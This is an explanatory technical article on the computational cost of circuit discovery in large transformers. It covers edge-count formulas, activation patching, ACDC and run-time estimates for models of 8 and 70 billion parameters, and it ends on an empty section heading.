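# The computational cost of circuit discovery in billion-parameter language models

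## What circuit discovery computes and where the cost comes from

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a neural network's computation that produces one behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that still produces the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off.

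Researchers developed many of the standard methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters are about 60 to 600 times larger, but the computation needed for the search can grow by much more, because the number of connections rises roughly with the square of the number of components and some methods require a separate computation for each connection.

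### The model as a graph

A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these components as reading from and writing to a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token vectors. Every head and every MLP takes the current sum as input and adds its output to the sum, where all later layers can use it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

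Because the stream is a sum, the input of any component splits into separate contributions. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ stands for the token vectors and $y_j$ for the output of an earlier component. The sum has a term for every earlier component, however many layers lie in between. A head in layer 10 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term of its input, and also indirectly, through whatever the intervening layers computed from it. One qualification concerns normalisation: the model rescales the sum before each component reads it, so the contributions add up exactly only before that step.

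This gives the computational graph, whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. An edge is one node's contribution to the input of a later node. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. This count includes separate edges to each head's query, key and value inputs.

An ordinary run of the model keeps a single running sum that each component reads, rather than handling these edges one by one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that distant layers are directly connected because the stream is additive, although the implementation computes these connections together. Running a model therefore takes computation roughly proportional to its number of parameters. The quadratic growth appears only when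 someone separates the sum into each component's contribution.

### Switching edges off

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) is the source of the example that most later work reuses. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small assigned the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads, which keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, here "John".

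Finding such heads requires a second prompt for comparison. The clean input is the sentence above, and the corrupted input makes a minimal change that calls for a different answer. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" should end with "John". Activation patching replaces an internal value from one run with the value from the other and measures the change in output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides the procedure into three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean input and then on the corrupted input, storing the activations (the internal values) each time, and then repeats the clean run with one activation overwritten by its corrupted counterpart. If the preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the overwritten component contributed to it.

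Patching a node changes what every later node receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them receives. Suppose $j$ is an S-inhibition head and $i$ a name mover head. The researcher subtracts $y_j$ from the input of $i$ and adds the corrupted value $\tilde{y}_j$, while all other nodes still receive $y_j$. A drop in the preference for "Mary" shows that this connection carries something needed for the task.

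The corrupted input determines which edges the search can find. In the pair above, a name occurs twice in both prompts, so an edge that carries only the information that a name is repeated has the same value in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. Wang and colleagues instead took their replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, which also removes the repetition and lets the search detect that edge. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

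An activation can also be replaced with zero or with an average. Setting it to zero needs no second prompt, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the activation's average value, and used averages instead. An average, however, can be a value the model never produces. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre. Values from a single corrupted run avoid this problem but require one additional run per example and the memory to hold its activations.

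### The formal objective

A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the edges outside it carry corrupted values. Researchers judge a circuit by its sparsity, which is the share of the model's edges it leaves out, and its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output on the task. They measure faithfulness in more than one way.

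A common choice is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the full model's distribution $p$ over next tokens and the circuit's distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The alternative is to measure only the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The two measures can disagree because the KL divergence also depends on the probabilities of other tokens. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens.

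Mueller and colleagues turn the logit difference $m$ into a ratio:

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component corrupted. In an invented example, the full model scores "Mary" 3.5 higher than "John", the fully corrupted model scores "John" 3.5 higher than "Mary", and the circuit scores "Mary" 2.8 higher than "John". The gap between the full and corrupted models is 7 and the circuit recovers 6.3 of it, so $f$ is 0.9, or 90%.

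The search problem follows directly. Bhaskar and colleagues state it as

$$\arg\min_{\mathcal{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[D\big(p_{\mathcal{G}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{C}}(y\mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1-\frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{G}|}\ge c$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ are now the edge sets of the circuit and the full model, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are a clean and a corrupted input, $D$ is a measure such as the KL divergence and $c$ is the required sparsity. In words: among all subgraphs below a given size, find the one whose output stays closest to the full model's, on average over the prompt pairs.

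### Why every practical method approximates

There are too many subgraphs to solve this by trying them all. Each edge is either in or out, so a graph with $|\mathcal{G}|$ edges has $2^{|\mathcal{G}|}$ subgraphs. For GPT-2 small that is $2^{32{,}491}$, a number with 9,781 digits. A strict size limit helps little, since there are still about $10^{293}$ ways to choose exactly 100 of the 32,491 edges.

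Route planners can find the shortest path without listing every path, but circuit discovery may have no similar shortcut through its huge number of candidates. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that several versions of the problem are NP-complete, including finding a circuit of bounded size that matches the network on a given input. This means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. The corresponding problems of finding the smallest circuit also resist efficient approximation in all five senses the paper considers.

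These are worst-case results about plain MLPs, with single neurons as the units and exact agreement as the criterion. They bear on neuron-level circuits in transformers, which contain MLPs, but extending them to a graph of heads and edges with a tolerance for error is an unproven inference. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this.

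The same paper shows that an algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit in polynomial time. Such a circuit works and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it, but there is no guarantee that the other neurons are necessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that procedures like ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which removes one element at a time, are suited to this easier problem. Even a successful run of such a method may therefore return a circuit with superfluous parts.

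The exact problem is difficult in practice because edges interact. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads, which normally do not copy the name to the output but begin to do so once the regular name movers are knocked out. Patching one head at a time can therefore understate a name mover's importance and make a backup head look dispensable. An exact search would have to consider such heads in combination, which makes the number of cases exponential.

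Most methods only approximate this. Some score each edge as if it acted alone, either by patching it or, in edge attribution patching (EAP), by estimating the effect from gradients. Others adjust all edges jointly and use the solution gradient descent reaches, without guaranteeing that it is the best one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) attributes the many approximate methods to the intractability of the exact search, and adds that the circuits they find can depend heavily on the chosen metric and cut-off.

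### Four kinds of cost

The compute needed for circuit discovery depends most visibly on the number of passes through the model. A forward pass computes the output from the input. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each internal value. A forward pass takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about 4, because each matrix product in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to carry the gradient to earlier layers and one to compute the gradient of the weights. Circuit discovery usually leaves the weights fixed, so software that skips the weight gradients can bring the 4 close to 2. These estimates leave out the part of attention that grows with the square of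 the prompt length, which is small for short prompts.

A forward pass of an 8-billion-parameter model on the 14-token Mary-and-John sentence takes about $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP. Assuming a graphics processor sustains 200 trillion FLOP per second, which is fairly favourable, the pass takes about a millisecond, and a GPU-hour (one processor used for one hour) provides $7.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. A single pass takes little compute, so the total depends mainly on how many passes a method needs. Exact patching needs a number of passes proportional to the number of edges, so both the compute per pass and the number of passes rise with the size of the model. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model to which Bhaskar and colleagues applied their method, has about 111 times the parameters of GPT-2 small and, with 3.88 million edges, about 119 times the edges. By this estimate, testing every edge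 once on a prompt of the same length takes about 13,000 times as much compute.

Even methods that need only a few passes require some computation for each edge, and in large models this can exceed the computation in a forward pass. Suppose a method performs one multiplication and one addition for every entry of each edge's vector. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, this takes about 50 million FLOP per token, compared with 234 million for a forward pass. In CodeLlama-13B, whose vectors have 5,120 entries, it takes about 40 billion, compared with 26 billion for a forward pass.

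Memory is a different kind of limit, because a run that does not fit cannot start. In 16-bit precision each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes and those of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes. Stored activations need additional memory. Normal inference can discard a component's output after adding it to the residual stream, but edge patching has to keep each node's output separately. For CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, these outputs take roughly 17 megabytes per token. A batch of 32 clean and corrupted pairs of 14 tokens each would need about 15 gigabytes for them, in addition to 26 gigabytes for the weights and the memory for any gradients.

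Either running time or memory use alone can make a method impractical. Mueller and colleagues report that, on larger models, exact patching takes too long and uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask over the edges, uses too much memory. They give no results for either method on their 2- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Circuit discovery also takes human time, which FLOP counts don't include. In the workflow Conmy and colleagues describe, a researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decides how finely to divide the model, and then patches until only the necessary parts remain. ACDC automates only the patching. A person still has to work out what each part does, as Wang and colleagues did for their 26 heads by examining attention patterns and designing separate experiments for different types of head. This work depends more on the size of the circuit than on the size of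 the model, but even very sparse circuits in large models can be large. The circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B keep about 0.04% of its edges, which is still on the order of 1,500 connections to explain.

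## Counting the edges before choosing a method

A researcher can count a model's edges before running it. The count depends only on the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer and the level of detail the researcher chooses for the graph. It largely determines which methods are computationally feasible.

### The edge formula

To update the vector at one position, an attention head computes a query from the residual stream at that position, and a key and a value from the residual stream at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and a key determines how much attention the key's position gets, and the head's output is the sum of the values weighted by that attention. An earlier component can therefore reach a head through three separate edges, one each for the query, key and value.

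Suppose a model has $L$ layers, numbered from 0, with $H$ heads and one MLP in each. Before layer $l$, the residual stream contains the input and the outputs of $l$ complete layers, which makes $1 + l(H+1)$ separate contributions. Each of the layer's $3H$ head inputs receives all of them. The MLP has a single input, which receives the same contributions and also those of the $H$ heads in its own layer. The model's output receives everything, or $1 + L(H+1)$ contributions. The total is

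$$|\mathcal{G}| = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\Big[3H\big(1+l(H+1)\big) + 1 + l(H+1) + H\Big] + 1 + L(H+1)$$

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) get the same sum in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* when they count the mask parameters their method has to learn.

In GPT-2 small, the first layer has only 49 incoming edges because its heads receive only the input. The last layer has 5,340. All 12 layers and the 157 edges into the output add up to the published total of 32,491.

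For large models, the sum is close to $1.5\,L^2H^2$, or one and a half times the square of the total number of heads. The factor is 1.5 because each head has three inputs but only half of all ordered pairs of heads run from an earlier layer to a later one. The count grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer, so doubling both multiplies it by about 16.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges by the formula |
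|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 | 12 | 32,491 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16 | 32 | 386,713 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 25 | 2,235,025 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,592,881 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 13 billion | 40 | 40 | 3,877,661 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 80 | 64 | 39,667,961 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to edge count. GPT-2 XL has less than a fifth of Llama-3-8B's parameters but 40% more edges, because it has 1,200 heads to Llama's 1,024. Its heads have 64 dimensions each instead of 128, so more of them fit into the same number of parameters.

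If the size of each head stays the same, doubling the number of heads per layer also doubles the width of the model's vectors, which roughly quadruples both the parameters and the edges. Doubling the number of layers also quadruples the edges but only doubles the parameters. Llama-3-70B is both wider and deeper than Llama-3-8B, and it has about 9 times the parameters and 25 times the edges.

The parameter count still determines how much compute each pass takes. Testing every edge once takes 40% more passes in GPT-2 XL than in Llama-3-8B, but each pass takes about a fifth of the compute, so the whole search takes roughly a quarter as much.

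### Why published counts differ

Some published edge counts match the formula exactly. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on finding the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small and 386,713 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, 432 more than the formula gives, because they draw each head as four nodes (query, key, value and output), which adds three internal edges for each of the 144 heads. If we add these internal edges and drop the MLP terms, the formula also gives the 305 edges they report for an attention-only model with two layers of 8 heads.

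For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues list 3,872,820 edges in their results, 4,841 fewer than the formula gives. Exactly 4,841 edges leave the input, with 121 going into each of the 40 layers and one into the output, so the results table appears to omit these edges. The rounded figure of 3.88 million elsewhere in their paper fits the full count.

These discrepancies are about 1% or less and hardly affect the cost, but a different choice of nodes can change the edge count by orders of magnitude. The next table counts the edges in several graphs the same way. The row for token positions assumes a 16-token prompt, and the last row counts only connections between neurons in different MLPs.

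| What the researcher tests | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs as nodes, without edges | 156 | 1,056 | 5,200 |
| Edges between whole layers | 325 | 2,145 | 13,041 |
| Edges between heads and MLPs, one input per head | 11,611 | 543,281 | 13,366,521 |
| Separate query, key and value inputs, shared keys and values counted once | 32,491 | 805,681 | 16,654,201 |
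| Separate query, key and value inputs for every head | 32,491 | 1,592,881 | 39,667,961 |
| The same, with separate edges at each token position | 578,608 | 25.9 million | 637 million |
| Edges between MLP neurons | 623 million | 102 billion | 2.6 trillion |

### What a coarser graph leaves out

In the smallest graphs, each attention layer and each MLP is one node. Even Llama-3-70B has only about 13,000 edges at this level, fewer than half as many as GPT-2 small has when each head is a separate node. But a layer's heads can do different or even opposing things. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains one head that copies the correct name in the Mary-and-John task and another that lowers the same name's score. A layer-level node adds their outputs, so the search can't keep one head and discard the other.

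Testing heads and MLPs individually as nodes doesn't show which of them communicate. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Earlier researchers had identified eight heads as the circuit. Keeping every connection among those heads takes 464 of the model's 1,377 edges, but those researchers thought only 37 mattered. The smaller graph is somewhat less faithful, with a KL divergence of 1.1 instead of 0.83, but it is a much more specific claim about how the model works.

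Giving each head a single input removes about two thirds of the edges. Conmy and colleagues used this simplification in one of their GPT-2 small runs, which finished in 8 minutes on a single A100 GPU. The resulting circuit can show that an S-inhibition head affects a name mover head, but not whether it changes where the name mover attends (through the query or key) or what it copies (through the value). That distinction is the main part of the explanation in this task, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries.

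In the Llama-3 models, groups of query heads share their keys and values. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads per layer, while Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads and 8 of each of the others. Counting each shared input once replaces $3H$ in the formula with $H + 2K$, where $K$ is the number of key-value heads per layer. This halves the count for Llama-3-8B and reduces it by 58% for Llama-3-70B.

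Wu and Barez count 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B by treating every query head as having its own key and value inputs. Counting shared inputs once would give 195,865. The smaller graph is closer to the actual computation, in which four query heads share one key vector. The larger graph lets researchers change the key for one query head while the other three use the original, which the ordinary model doesn't allow. This can reveal that a key matters to only one head in the group, but it requires software that copies the key for each head.

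The choice of graph also affects reported sparsity. A circuit of 5,000 edges, one of the sizes that Wu and Barez examine, has a sparsity of 98.7% in the larger graph and 97.4% in the smaller one. Sparsity figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the graphs were drawn the same way.

Limiting which layers feed each attention head also shrinks the graph. Wei and colleagues studied the speech models HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 with a method that learns which weights and edges to keep. The learned masks removed most query and key edges from early layers, so Wei and colleagues kept only the edges into each head from its own layer and the preceding one, and left the MLP inputs unrestricted. If edges from $k$ layers are kept, each layer has about $3kH(H+1)$ edges into its heads, however deep the model is. With $k = 2$, this would leave about 0.22 million edges in Llama-3-8B and 2.2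 million in Llama-3-70B, a reduction by factors of 7 and 18.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On HuBERT, accuracy on unseen recordings fell from 79.4% to 71.3% for consonant recognition but hardly changed for keyword spotting (91.4% and 91.1%). On Wav2Vec 2.0, accuracy rose for several tasks. Removing the long-range MLP edges as well lowered accuracy much more, to 8.3% for consonant recognition on HuBERT.

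These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. The circuits often classify better than the original model does with the same classifier on top, which suggests that learning the masks partly retrains the model. The original model may therefore use the deleted edges even when the circuit's accuracy is high. A search on the restricted graph also cannot find a direct connection from a head in layer 2 to a head in layer 10, even if the model relies on it.

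### Neurons

Nodes can also be smaller than heads and MLPs. Each MLP in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons, so every pair of layers has about 206 million possible connections between neurons, and the 496 pairs of layers have 102 billion. Just storing a 2-byte score for each connection would take about 204 gigabytes, over twelve times the memory for the model's weights.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at the level of neurons only on tiny transformers, which they made by compiling short programs into weights. In one that computes the proportion of x's in a list, ACDC kept only nodes that the program used. A head-level graph of a large model treats each MLP as one node, so it cannot show which neurons within the MLP are involved. Some researchers instead use learned features as nodes, which are easier to interpret than neurons but require additional trained models.

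### Separate edges for each token position

All the graphs so far use the same edge for every token in the prompt, which hides cases where a head does different things at different positions. For example, one head in the model that completes Python documentation has two functions at two positions. Conmy and colleagues could not separate them because they left positions out of the graph to keep the run time down on long prompts.

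Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give each node a separate copy at every token position. Most edges then connect components at the same position. Information moves between positions only inside attention heads, so the graph also needs crossing edges, which represent the effect of a query, key or value at one position on the same head's output at another. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, this gives approximately

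$$T\,|\mathcal{G}| + 3LH\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

edges. For a 16-token prompt in Llama-3-8B the result is 25.9 million. Haklay and colleagues report an average of 25.7 million for one version of the Mary-and-John task, whose prompts vary in length, and 593,474 for GPT-2 small.

With short prompts, repeating the ordinary edges accounts for nearly all of the increase. The number of crossing edges grows with the square of the prompt length and, by this estimate, exceeds the number of repeated ordinary edges in Llama-3-8B once a prompt is longer than about 1,000 tokens.

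Testing this many edges one at a time would be impractical, so Haklay and colleagues extend the gradient-based method, EAP. For a crossing edge, they first recompute the head's output with one query, key or value replaced by its corrupted counterpart. Replacing a value leaves the attention pattern unchanged, while replacing a query or key changes the pattern itself. They then multiply the change in the head's output by the gradient of the task metric:

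$$\Delta m \approx (z^{*} - z)^\top \nabla_{z}\, m$$

Here $z$ is the head's original output, $z^{*}$ is its output after the replacement, and $m$ is the metric. The head's output can be recomputed from stored activations, so a crossing edge does not need its own pass through the whole model.

The finer graph avoids two errors that come from adding an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero and ranks last, although it matters a great deal at both. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

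Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. When positive and negative scores could cancel, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed from those in a ranking without cancellation. Rankings computed in the same way from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. For the second error, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. At most a factor of 12 comes from the comparison itself, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include an edge at all 12 positions of the prompt even if it matters at only one. In Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits also reproduced the model's top prediction at much smaller sizes, both on the Mary-and-John task and on a test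 of gender bias in interpreting pronouns.

Part of the additional work is preparing the data. Scores can be averaged over prompts only if the positions correspond, and in ordinary text the seventh token has no fixed role. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the first name or the action, and add up the scores within each span. This makes the final graph smaller, but the method still has to score the edges between individual tokens first. Positive and negative scores can also cancel again within a span.

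A person or a language model can define the spans. In the automated version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a set of spans from 15 example prompts, then labelled each prompt in a separate call. With 500 prompts for discovery and 500 for evaluation, one run takes about 1,000 calls before any retries. Haklay and colleagues ran the procedure three times per task. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels, as long as the language model was also told which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

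A position-aware circuit also covers a narrower range of prompts, because the spans must always appear in the same order. Haklay and colleagues had to split the Mary-and-John task into two datasets, one with the indirect object as the first name and one with it as the second, and search for a circuit in each.

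## Testing edges one at a time

The most direct way to find out whether an edge matters is to patch it and run the model. ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) does this one edge at a time until it has covered the whole graph. Each test measures the actual effect of deleting an edge at that point in the search, so researchers often judge faster methods by how well they match ACDC. The algorithm requires up to one forward pass per edge, each on the full set of examples.

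### The algorithm

ACDC first runs the model on the corrupted inputs and stores the output of every node. It also records the full model's predictions on the clean inputs. Then it sorts the nodes from the output back to the input, so that it reaches a node only after every node that reads from it. Beginning with the complete graph, it repeats these steps:

1. Take the next node in the order and pick one of the edges leading into it.
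2. Replace the value on this edge with its corrupted counterpart and run the model. Edges that ACDC deleted earlier keep their corrupted values.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the new ones, averaged over the examples.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on to the next edge into the same node or, after the last one, to the next node.

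If $H$ is what remains of the graph $\mathcal{G}$ at a given moment, ACDC deletes edge $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{G}\,\|\,H\setminus\{e\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{G}\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

In one of their runs on the Mary-and-John task, Conmy and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.0575. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remaining graph has a divergence of 0.20. Patching an edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover raises it to 0.45, so the edge stays. Patching the next edge raises it only to 0.21, so ACDC deletes that edge, and the next test starts from 0.21.

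Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it computes can reach the output, so the edges leading into it don't need to be tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, describes ACDC as following only the retained edges further upstream. The number of tests therefore depends on the threshold as well as the graph. A higher threshold disconnects more nodes early, which leaves fewer edges to test.

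Testing an edge takes only one pass if the program stores the divergence from before the deletion, but Wu and Barez count two.

The threshold also doesn't limit the final divergence. Each deletion can add almost $\tau$, and there are thousands of deletions, so a researcher who wants a certain faithfulness has to repeat the search at several thresholds. In *PAHQ*, a paper on speeding up ACDC, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) swept 21 thresholds between 0.001 and 3.16, as Conmy and colleagues had done. A full curve of faithfulness against sparsity therefore takes 21 searches, and those at the lowest thresholds take longest.

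Those slow searches are sometimes necessary. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the correct name, only at very small thresholds. At 0.004, for example, it recovered them in a circuit of 443 edges that also included several heads the manual analysis had not identified. When they used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold.

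### Why each decision has to wait for the last

Each test compares the graph left by all earlier deletions with the same graph minus one more edge, so the result can depend on what was deleted before. Conmy and colleagues show this with a one-layer toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output, like the inputs of an OR gate. When ACDC patches the first head's edge, the output doesn't change because the second head still supplies the signal, so ACDC deletes the edge. Patching the second head's edge then disrupts the output, so ACDC keeps that edge. The final circuit still produces the output but contains only one of the two heads.

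If two processors had tested these edges at the same time against the full graph, each test would have shown no effect, and deleting both edges would have broken the circuit. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small cause the same problem in a real model, and researchers can't know in advance which edges back each other up.

The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tests edges. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so nothing in the model determines which one ACDC should test first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that just renumbering the heads within a layer can change the circuit, but hardly reduces its quality. On a task where a small model continues a repeated phrase, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing the heads of each layer in ascending order.

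Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined this instability on a larger scale. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They ran three extractions for each model and each range of token frequencies. Repeated extractions gave circuits that had different edges but performed the same computation. They suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, but three runs take three times as much computation as one.

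### Why published run times differ

Reported run times for GPT-2 small range from 8 minutes to more than 11 hours. The table below shows each time divided by the number of edges in the graph, as if ACDC had tested every edge. The edge counts come from the formula in the previous section.

| Source | Model | Examples | GPU | Run time | Edges | Time per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | GPT-2 small, one input per head | 50 | A100 | 8 min | 11,611 | 41 ms |
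| Wang, Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | not given | H20 | 99 min | 32,491 | 183 ms |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 200 | H100 | 5.2 h | 32,491 | 578 ms |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 400 | H100 | 11.3 h | 32,491 | 1,254 ms |
| Wu and Barez | GPT-2 Large | 1 | A100 | 5 h | 810,703 | 22 ms |

The 5.2-hour run took 39 times as long as the 8-minute run. It used four times as many examples and a graph with 2.8 times as many edges, which together account for a factor of 11. The remaining factor of 3.5 probably comes from the threshold and the software, not the hardware, because the longer run used the faster processor, an H100. Conmy and colleagues mention that their runs sometimes took several hours when they kept more than 10% of the edges. Wang, Yang and colleagues timed their 99-minute run at a threshold of 0.001, less than a fiftieth of the threshold in the 8-minute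 run.

The 8-minute figure is therefore a poor guide to how long ACDC takes in general, especially since it comes from the smaller graph with one input per head. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) says the graph was simplified so that the run would finish in a reasonable time. Ferrando and Voita (2024) nevertheless use the 8 minutes as the baseline in *Information Flow Routes* when they describe their method as about 100 times faster.

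Doubling the examples from 200 to 400 slightly more than doubled the time, as expected if most of the work is proportional to the amount of text. In the GPT-2 Large run, however, each edge took 22 milliseconds, although the arithmetic in two forward passes on a single short sentence would take an A100 only about a quarter of a millisecond at the favourable rate assumed earlier. Most of that time probably went into starting thousands of small operations, which takes almost as long for a little data as for a lot.

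### Estimates for 8 and 70 billion parameters

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia-1.4B. The model has 1.4 billion parameters, but its 24 layers have only 16 heads each, so it has about 232,000 edges, less than a third as many as GPT-2 Large. Cost estimates for models with 8 billion parameters or more are extrapolations, and two reasonable methods give very different answers.

One way to estimate the GPU time for larger models is to scale up the 5.2-hour run with 200 examples. Llama-3-8B has 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 small and 68 times as many parameters, so the search needs 49 times as many passes and each takes 68 times as much compute. This gives about 17,500 GPU-hours, or two years on a single GPU. Llama-3-70B has 1,221 times as many edges as GPT-2 small and 598 times as many parameters, which gives an estimate of 3.8 million GPU-hours.

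The other method counts only the arithmetic. With 200 examples of 20 tokens, a forward pass takes $6.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP in Llama-3-8B and $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ in Llama-3-70B. If the hardware sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak in 16-bit precision, these passes take 0.16 and 1.4 seconds. Testing every edge once then takes about 70 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B and 15,000 for Llama-3-70B.

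The estimates differ by a factor of about 250 for both models because both methods scale the same way with edges and parameters. The factor comes entirely from the original run on GPT-2 small, which took over five hours, though its arithmetic would have taken 76 seconds at the ideal rate.

Part of this inefficiency comes from assembling a separate input for each head, which requires reading the outputs of all earlier nodes from memory. These reads can take much longer than the arithmetic. For GPT-2 small, a program that reads each edge's vector separately in 32-bit precision moves about 400 gigabytes per test with 200 examples. Moving this data takes an H100 at least 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for the arithmetic of the forward pass.

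Large models use a GPU more efficiently in some respects, since each operation does more work and fixed delays matter less, so a well-written program should need fewer GPU-hours than the higher estimate. A program that assembles inputs edge by edge would not come close to the lower estimate, because the number of edges grows so fast. To get close, a program would have to start from the shared running sum and correct it only where the clean and corrupted values differ from what a node should receive.

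The order in which ACDC tests edges also allows for less computation than either estimate assumes. While it tests edges into layer 20, all earlier layers still have their complete inputs, so their outputs are the same as in the clean run. A program can store these outputs and recompute only from layer 20 onwards. Because later layers have more incoming edges, this would reduce the total arithmetic to roughly a third.

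Even so, more hardware can shorten the search only so much. A researcher can divide one test's examples among several GPUs, or run different thresholds on different machines, but can't divide the edges among GPUs without changing the algorithm. If each test on Llama-3-70B takes at least 20 milliseconds, however many GPUs work on it, then nearly 40 million tests in sequence take over nine days. The corresponding minimum for Llama-3-8B is about nine hours. Bhaskar and colleagues consider the number of steps prohibitive for CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, more than Llama-3-8B but far fewer than Llama-3-70B.

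### Making each test cheaper with lower precision

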